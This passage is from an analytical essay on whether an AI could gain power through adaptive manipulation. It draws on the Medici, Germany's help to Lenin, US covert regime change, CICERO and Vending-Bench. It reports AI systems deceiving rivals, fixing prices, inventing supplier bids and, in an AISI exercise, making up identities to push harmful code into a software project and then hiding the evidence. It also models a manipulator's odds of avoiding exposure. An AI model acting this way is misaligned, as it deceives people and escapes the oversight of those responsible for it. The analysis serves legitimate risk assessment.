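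This is a good argument against that method, but persuasion only requires predicting how people respond on average. A shopkeeper who cuts prices can expect more customers without knowing which passers-by will come in. AI Impacts accepts that statistical predictions about people may be possible, but warns that the statistics could themselves change chaotically.

The persuasion experiments suggest that average responses are stable enough to use. In the contest with the debaters, the AI did not simulate its listeners and followed the same basic instruction with everyone: supply information. It did better than the human persuaders in all ten policy debates and, by a statistically clear margin, in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models details about the person they were talking to, such as their existing opinion and the reasons for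 it. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

An average success rate is less useful to a manipulator who needs one particular person. Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48 per cent supported it after the conversation. That would be a very good result for a campaign, but an AI that needs a particular minister's consent would have about an even chance of getting it, and ministers have more at stake than people answering a survey. AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective human brainwashing to see how much control over an individual is possible, but it had not done so itself.

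### Waiting for the results

A chatbot sees a person's reply within seconds and can ask about their opinion a few minutes later. Institutions take much longer to respond. A new school curriculum may affect elections only when the pupils are old enough to vote, and a judge appointed this year may not hear the case that matters until the 2040s.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric motors did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around the new machines. Anyone who judged electrification by its first ten years would have abandoned a strategy that later worked.

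Feedback may be out of date by the time a manipulator receives it. If changing conditions make half of its lessons useless every two years, 97 per cent of lessons that take a month to learn will still be valid when they are learned, compared with 25 per cent of those that take four years and 6 per cent of those that take eight. Greater intelligence could help an AI guess which lessons still apply, but the AI would still have to wait for slow events such as court hearings.

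The AI could instead look for earlier signs of success, such as a committee vote or a change in a party's programme. These help only if they are closely linked to the final result. In the petition experiments, opinions and signatures were only minutes apart, yet the best method by one measure was not the best by the other.

A manipulator also can't always learn faster by running many trials at once. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is not written down, so developers of AI products may have to learn separately in each one. They also expect societies to limit experiments on people and institutions. A secret manipulator could ignore the ethical limits, but it would still have to find out how each ministry or company works, and each trial would give more people a chance to notice something odd.

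### Ten steps, with and without second chances

A manipulator that can recover from its mistakes is much more likely to complete a long route to power. Suppose the route has ten steps, such as winning an adviser's trust or getting a proposal onto an agenda, and each attempt at a step has an 80 per cent chance of success. With only one try per step, the chance of completing the route is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

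If the AI can see when it has failed and may try each step up to three times, it fails at a step only when all three tries fail. Its chance of completing a step is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten is 92 per cent. The AI gains this improvement by retrying, without getting any better at predicting or persuading.

Failures can also give the AI away. If each failed try has a chance e of exposing the AI and ending the whole attempt, the chance of getting through one step is

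0.8 × [1 + 0.2(1 − e) + (0.2(1 − e))²]

The three terms in the square brackets stand for success on the first, second and third try. The table also shows what happens if each try has only a 50 per cent chance of success, which is closer to the AI's record with people who disagreed with it.

| Rules | Route completed, 80% per try | Route completed, 50% per try |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 11% | 0.1% |
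| Up to three tries, no exposure | 92% | 26% |
| Up to three tries, 10% risk of exposure after each failure | 74% | 15% |
| Up to three tries, 50% risk of exposure after each failure | 30% | 1.5% |

Retries also take time. If each try had an 80 per cent chance of success, the AI would need about 12 tries to complete the route. If it had to wait a year for each result, the plan would take about 12 years, and it would have to keep working through every change of government and technology in that time.

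All these figures assume that the steps, and repeated tries at the same step, are independent, which they may not be. For example, 80 per cent of societies might be careless enough for every step to work, and the other 20 per cent so well guarded that every step fails. From the AI's point of view, each try would still have an 80 per cent chance of success, but the AI would complete the whole route 80 per cent of the time, with or without retries. That is much higher than the figure under independence for a route with one try per step, and somewhat lower than the figure for one with three.

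Success at one step can also make the next one easier, because an AI that has won an official's trust can ask for introductions. Failure can make the next step harder even if nobody exposes the AI, since a minister who has rejected a proposal may not want to hear it again a month later.

A real manipulator also wouldn't have to follow a fixed list of steps. If a route through one ministry closed, it could look for another, which would be like having more tries. It would do best where there are many routes and the people on different routes don't share information.

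### When people notice the pattern

A manipulator's methods could become less effective as people respond to them, as profitable patterns in markets do. AI Impacts calls markets *anti-inductive* for this reason. Suppose the first of the ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of success per try, but people learn from each step, so the chance drops by five points per step and reaches 35 per cent at the last. With three tries per step and no exposure, the chance of completing the route is 32 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if every step kept the 80 per cent chance.

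People are slow to adapt within a single conversation. In the 2026 contest, listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect people much.

Practice didn't close the gap for rival persuaders either. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them study their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could have been due to chance.

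But rivals can use AI too, which the experiments didn't test because every listener heard only one side. In a referendum where both campaigns have equally persuasive systems, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the systems could then gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. An AI that secretly advised both campaigns would be in a similar position.

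Defenders, like the manipulator, need large samples to detect small effects. An outside group would need about 78,000 volunteers to show that a chatbot was shifting its users' opinions by one point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues needed only about 80 volunteers, who made thousands of searches, because the effect of search rankings is so large. But investigators don't have to measure opinions if they can read the chatbot's conversations or inspect its instructions. They may also need only one clear case of deception to turn people against the chatbot, whereas the manipulator has to avoid discovery at every step.

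### Which settings favour an adaptive strategy?

A popular service that recommends news, products or causes is a good setting for adaptive manipulation. An AI running one could try messages on millions of users, see the results within minutes or days, and quietly drop the messages that fail. It could probably raise money or draw attention to a cause without forecasting more than a week ahead.

Adaptive manipulation is likely to fail when the AI needs one decision from a few alert people and gets only one attempt, as in persuading a country's generals to abandon an elected government. It is also likely to fail when the rules would change before the result appears, as in a plan to reshape a supreme court over thirty years. In such cases, the AI would depend on long-range prediction almost as much as if it had written the whole plan in advance.

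An AI adviser to a head of government falls in between. It gets quick replies, and the leader may listen to it for years, but it can't run a controlled test and could lose its position if a single lie were discovered. Copies of the same system could partly make up for this by advising thousands of executives and sharing what they learned. But they would still learn mainly how executives respond on average, and the leader who mattered most to them might be unusual.

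An AI therefore tends to get the most feedback where each success brings it the least power. A chatbot can learn a lot about how to persuade people to give a pound to charity or sign a petition, but neither puts it in charge of anything. To turn many small successes into power, it would need either to accumulate them, for example as money or as people's dependence on its services, or at some point to get the consent of a few people who can refuse. The more it relies on accumulation, the less it has to predict about any one person.

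## Did people and AI systems that gained influence plan far ahead or adapt?

Histories of power are mostly about people who gained it, so they are a poor guide to how well a method works. Suppose 1,000 ambitious families each have a 1 per cent chance of ruling their city. About ten will succeed, and each success will look like the result of skill. A single success can prove that someone has gained power by adapting, but estimating how often adapting works requires a list of attempts that includes the failures. The record of secret manipulation may also be biased the other way, because the most successful cases may never be discovered.

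### The Medici in Florence

Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, took control of Florence in 1434, and his family dominated the city for three centuries. Machiavelli, writing almost a hundred years later, attributed this to Cosimo's deep and ruthless scheming. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, argue that there was no grand design.

They began with 215 politically prominent families and found marriage or business ties for 92 of them, mostly in a 1978 book by the historian Dale Kent. They recorded nine kinds of tie, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships. The families that supported the Medici were about as rich as those that supported their rivals, the oligarchs, with a median wealth of roughly 21,000 florins on each side.

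Oligarch families had intermarried so much that many of them could claim to lead, but the Medici's supporters had few ties to anyone except the Medici. Some supporters were patricians, members of old and respected families, who lived in other parts of the city and had married into the Medici family. Others were "new men", from families that had only recently entered politics, who lived nearby and did business with the Medici. The patricians and the new men despised each other and seldom met, so they were unlikely to unite against the Medici.

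This mattered in September 1434. The oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his allies to bring their troops and seize the city hall. Only some of them came, and while he tried to gather more, others drifted away. The Medici's supporters mobilised at once, although the oligarchs had exiled Cosimo to Venice a year earlier. Albizzi's side gave up without a battle, and Cosimo came home.

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's way of operating *robust action*. He made moves that served several purposes at once and committed him to none of them. If he lent money to a neighbour, nobody could be sure whether it was business, friendship or politics. He rarely spoke in public, and he usually answered pleas for help with little more than a promise to look into them. His aim was "maintaining discretionary options across unforeseeable futures" while his rivals had to reveal their intentions.

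The idea came from research by Eric Leifer, who found that expert chess players often choose moves that keep several lines of play open, especially when the position is balanced. *Robust Action* (Healy, 2003) adds that ambiguity is vital in real contests, where people scheme against each other and nobody knows how things will turn out.

### How do we know that Cosimo had no long-range plan?

The best evidence that Cosimo de' Medici didn't plan his network far ahead is that his enemies' decisions shaped much of it. In 1378 Florence's wool workers rose up and briefly took over the state. After the oligarchs regained power in 1382, they refused to marry into families that had collaborated with the rebels, including the Medici. In the records that Padgett and Ansell collected, no Medici married anyone from the family's own quarter of the city between 1395 and 1420. The family had to find patrician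 partners elsewhere, often among other outcasts. Cosimo was born in 1389, so he could hardly have arranged this.

The dates of the marriages also suggest that the family learned gradually. Before 1411, one of the Medici's five dated marriages was with a family from Santo Spirito, a quarter the oligarchs had neglected. The share rose to two of seven in the 1410s, three of ten in the 1420s, and all four in the early 1430s. These numbers are small, and Padgett and Ansell had to estimate many of the dates.

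The Medici also passed up an easy way to gain supporters. At least 90 per cent of the new men who had business or political ties with them became active members of their party. If building a party had been their only aim, they would presumably have sought ties with many more new men.

Cosimo was so secretive that he could have had a plan and left no trace of it. Marriage records help because they show what his family did, but they can't show when he first wanted to rule. Padgett and Ansell think he recognised the political potential of his network only during the war with Milan, which began in 1424. That leaves up to ten years in which he may have pursued power deliberately.

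Cosimo's rise is good evidence that someone can gain lasting power without foreseeing how. It is weaker evidence that someone can adapt their way to a distant goal chosen in advance, which is the strategy that worries Yudkowsky. According to Padgett and Ansell, Cosimo had ordinary aims as a banker, a father and a politician, but no overall goal that ranked them. The Medici came to rule Florence, but this doesn't show that they could have reached a goal they had chosen in 1400.

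An AI might not need to plan far ahead, since power is useful for almost any goal. A popular AI adviser could also end up in a position rather like Cosimo de' Medici's, where many people depend on it but have little contact with each other. But Cosimo had a bank and relatives by marriage, and his supporters knew whom they were supporting. An AI that had to hide its ambitions would find it harder to call on its followers in a crisis.

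### Germany's bet on Lenin

In early 1917 Germany was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west. A revolution in March overthrew the tsar, but the new Provisional Government meant to stay in the war. Lenin, who led a small revolutionary party called the Bolsheviks, wanted Russia to pull out, but he was in exile in Switzerland. In April German officials let him and about thirty other people cross Germany by train to return to Russia. The officials hoped he would add to the disorder there and strengthen the demand for peace, so that Germany could move troops west before the Americans arrived in force.

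The officials got what they wanted within a year. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and agreed to a ceasefire in December. In March 1918 they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, in which Russia gave up Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic provinces.

Nobody in Berlin could have predicted how this result came about. In July the Provisional Government ordered Lenin's arrest, and he went into hiding. His party recovered largely because a general, Lavr Kornilov, seemed to be attempting a coup, and the government needed the Bolsheviks' help to stop him. The Germans didn't have to foresee any of this, because Russia was already unstable and they would have lost very little if Lenin had failed. It is also hard to say how much difference he made, since Russian soldiers were deserting in large numbers and another government might have made peace too.

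The later consequences were much worse for Germany. It had to keep large forces in the east to hold what it had won, and its major offensive in the west failed. In November 1918 German sailors and workers set up councils like those in Russia, the Kaiser abdicated, and the Bolsheviks cancelled the treaty two days after the armistice. Erich Ludendorff, one of the two generals who directed the German war effort, later wrote that the journey had been justified on military grounds, but that the government should have made sure Germany didn't fall as well. The army of the Soviet Union, the state Lenin founded, captured Berlin in 1945.

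German officials could follow events in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, and send the Bolsheviks money. But they couldn't undo Lenin's return, and once his party was in power they had little control over it or over Russia's course. They achieved a goal less than a year away without a detailed forecast, through one intervention in a political system that was already close to collapse.

The journey is also famous partly because it worked. During the same war, Germany supported rebels in Ireland and India and encouraged Muslims to rise up against the British and French empires, with little success. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance to Mexico. British intelligence intercepted it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

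### Sixty-four attempts to change a government

The best available list of attempts at political manipulation that includes failures covers the Cold War. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used archives to compile all known American attempts to overthrow foreign governments in this period. Covert methods included sponsoring coups, trying to assassinate leaders and helping dissidents.

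Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) discuss her results in *Roundtable 13-3*. Between 1947 and 1989, the United States made 64 covert attempts at regime change, and in 25 of them (39 per cent) a government it supported came to power. Four of its six overt attempts succeeded. With only six overt cases, the difference could easily be luck. If overt attempts had the same 39 per cent chance of success, at least four out of six would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

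The success rate depended heavily on the target. Attempts to overthrow hostile Communist governments failed 18 times in a row. Attempts to stop a country from becoming a threat, or to keep control of a neighbour, succeeded about half the time. The United States did best against weak democracies that were its allies.

The Americans knew when an attempt had failed, yet they seem to have learned little from it. In all 18 of the failures against Communist governments, they relied on supporting dissidents. Of the 19 operations they started and finished by 1958, 4 succeeded. In the last decade of the Cold War, 6 out of 16 did, which might be an improvement or chance. An adaptive strategy works only if someone changes course in response to bad results, and a government may have reasons not to. O'Rourke argues that covert operations cost so much less than invasions that policymakers often thought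 they might as well try one, even when it would probably fail.

The long-term results matter more for the dispute about manipulation, because American leaders wanted governments that would stay friendly. The governments they installed were no more likely to vote with the United States at the United Nations than governments it had left alone, and were just as likely to have a military dispute with it in the next ten years. Such disputes were considerably more likely after failed attempts. The targeted countries were also more likely to suffer civil wars or mass killings, especially after failures. Some of these troubles might have happened anyway, since the United States didn't choose its targets at random.

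Even when the United States replaced a foreign government, it usually didn't get the lasting change in behaviour it wanted. O'Rourke attributes this to the new leaders often facing the same pressures as the old ones. A manipulator who puts an ally into a key position could have the same problem.

Rovner and colleagues question how to count success. One reviewer, Jenna Jordan, points out that some operations in Eastern Europe may have been meant only to make Soviet rule more costly, so they might count as failures even though they did what their planners wanted. She also doubts that military disputes are a good measure of whether a new government shares American aims. Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, calls the 25 successes "nominal" because several had dismal consequences. Even when a friendly government came to power, that doesn't prove the American operation put it there.

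The outcomes can also be hard to date. The roundtable dates the American-backed rebels' rise to power in Afghanistan to 1989, but the Soviet-backed government held on until 1992.

O'Rourke finds that most of the operations did not stay secret. This could be partly because the list can't include operations that nobody has discovered.

An AI's chance of success could be lower or higher than 39 per cent. The United States had money, weapons and thousands of agents, which an AI limited to messages would lack. On the other hand, O'Rourke blames many of the failures on vague orders, poor supervision of local agents and a habit of abandoning allies, and copies of one AI might coordinate better than an intelligence agency and its hired rebels. But she also blames counterintelligence in the target countries, which an AI would face too. A government fighting for its survival has strong reasons to resist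 and expose the plot.

### CICERO replans every turn

Historians have to guess at Cosimo's thinking, but engineers know how their own AI systems choose moves. CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, was one of the first AI systems designed to influence people through conversation. It played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 key locations. The players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They can break their promises, but it is hard to win without allies.

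CICERO didn't need a plan for the whole game because it recalculated its move every turn and whenever new messages arrived. It used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player was likely to do, then searched for a move that would do well against those predictions without straying too far from how people normally play. A language model wrote messages to fit that move and the move CICERO was trying to get the other player to make. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would harm CICERO's position.

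Meta entered CICERO in 40 anonymous games against 82 people in an online league. It won 25.8 per cent of the available points on average, more than twice its opponents' average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

The rules of Diplomacy helped CICERO a great deal. Players can see the whole board, only certain moves are legal, and each player learns within minutes who kept their word. The players also all have the same goal. CICERO had learned from records of more than 125,000 earlier games. Someone trying to manipulate a government has no records of thousands of nearly identical governments to learn from, and can't start over with the same parliament 40 times.

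Later research also cast doubt on how much CICERO's messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed about two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO usually beat the people, but mainly through better tactics, and it was not very good at deceiving or persuading them. CICERO shows that replanning every turn works in a closed game, but it is weak evidence that an AI can steer people with words.

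General-purpose language models have since become better at this kind of deception. In 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, had a range of them play *Diplomacy* against each other. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its rivals. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. It then betrayed Claude and won. These rivals were other AI systems, which may have been easier to fool than experienced human players.

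### A simulated year of selling drinks

Business simulations last much longer than a game of *Diplomacy*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The AI must order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is its average over five runs. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the AI starts with $500 and sends or receives 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run.

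In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record on Andon Labs' vending test, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented bids from suppliers. When Andon Labs introduced the test, it estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times the record. The models can now keep a business going through thousands of messages, but they are still far from running it well.

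Andon Labs also has a competitive version, in which several AI systems run machines in the same place and can email each other. In a contest that July, TechFeed reports, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) appears to mix these results with Opus 5's record from the solo test.)

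Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of how Sol treated its competitors. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This took almost no foresight, because Sol gave up only one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle to become the cheapest seller, and it could see from its sales whether the trick was working.

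Another model came up with a longer scheme. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, creating "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate the competitor's prices. This resembles the Medici's position in Florence, except that Fable 5 wrote down its intention in advance.

Newer models don't always show more of this behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price-fixing schemes than earlier models and also made less money. Deception may have helped the earlier models earn more, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show this.

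The simulation has none of the friends, journalists and regulators who might interfere with a real business. AI systems have done worse with real customers. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. Anthropic said newer models did better later that year, after it gave them better tools and stricter procedures.

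Futurism describes a similar trial in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where one AI ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Staff talked the first AI into giving things away and used forged documents to undermine the chief executive. The first AI, which had started with $1,000, also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin.

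The customers in that office were manipulating the AI. It got feedback all day, but much of it came from people lying to see what they could get. Those models are now out of date, and their successors may be harder to fool. The trial still shows that an adaptive strategy can fail when the people it is meant to influence can tell that the AI adjusts to what they say.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

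In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a case involving real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, made up several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

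The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It adapted by responding to what people did and trying to recover from setbacks, and it doesn't seem to have needed a long-range forecast. But the episode lasted at most four days, and the agent's aim was to finish a task, which is much more modest than gaining power.

AISI says the behaviour was new and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. It also cautions that its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means. AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

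Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, so most of what is known comes from AISI's account. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

### Length, feedback, opposition and second chances

| Case | Length | Feedback | Opposition | Second chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medici | decades | constant, from people they knew | rival families | yes, even after exile |
| Lenin's journey | under a year to the first goal | regular news, but little control | Russia's Provisional Government | none once he had arrived |
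| American regime change | usually months or years | clear on who held power, slow on lasting results | governments fighting for survival | new attempts, but failures made enemies |
| CICERO | hours | full, after every turn | six human players | a new game |
| Vending-Bench 2 | one simulated year | daily sales | dishonest suppliers, sometimes rival AIs | a new run |
| AISI's agent | up to four days | replies from real people | a maintainer and a security team | new identities, until AISI stopped it |

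The AI systems did best where they got quick feedback and could start again without lasting consequences. CICERO lost nothing outside the game when an ally turned against it, and Andon Labs can run its simulation as often as it likes. AISI's agent also got quick feedback, but the maintainer it was dealing with could refuse, and its activity set off a security alarm. That is only one case, and a less careful maintainer might have accepted the code.

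Cosimo also needed his opponents to be lenient. The oligarchs had him in their power in 1433 and could have killed him, but they exiled him instead, and his network brought him back a year later. Operators who caught their AI seeking power might be less lenient, though the AI might have copies elsewhere.

None of these cases combines a specific goal decades away, determined opponents and clear success. AI agents have been capable of this sort of behaviour for only a few years, so nobody could have seen one carry out a twenty-year plan. In the longest human success, the family seems not to have chosen its goal until late. The Germans and Americans had definite aims, but they were much better at removing an obstacle than at controlling what followed.

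An AI that wanted a particular kind of society would probably have the same trouble. An AI that only gathered influence would be harder for its opponents to recognise, because it might do only useful work for many years.
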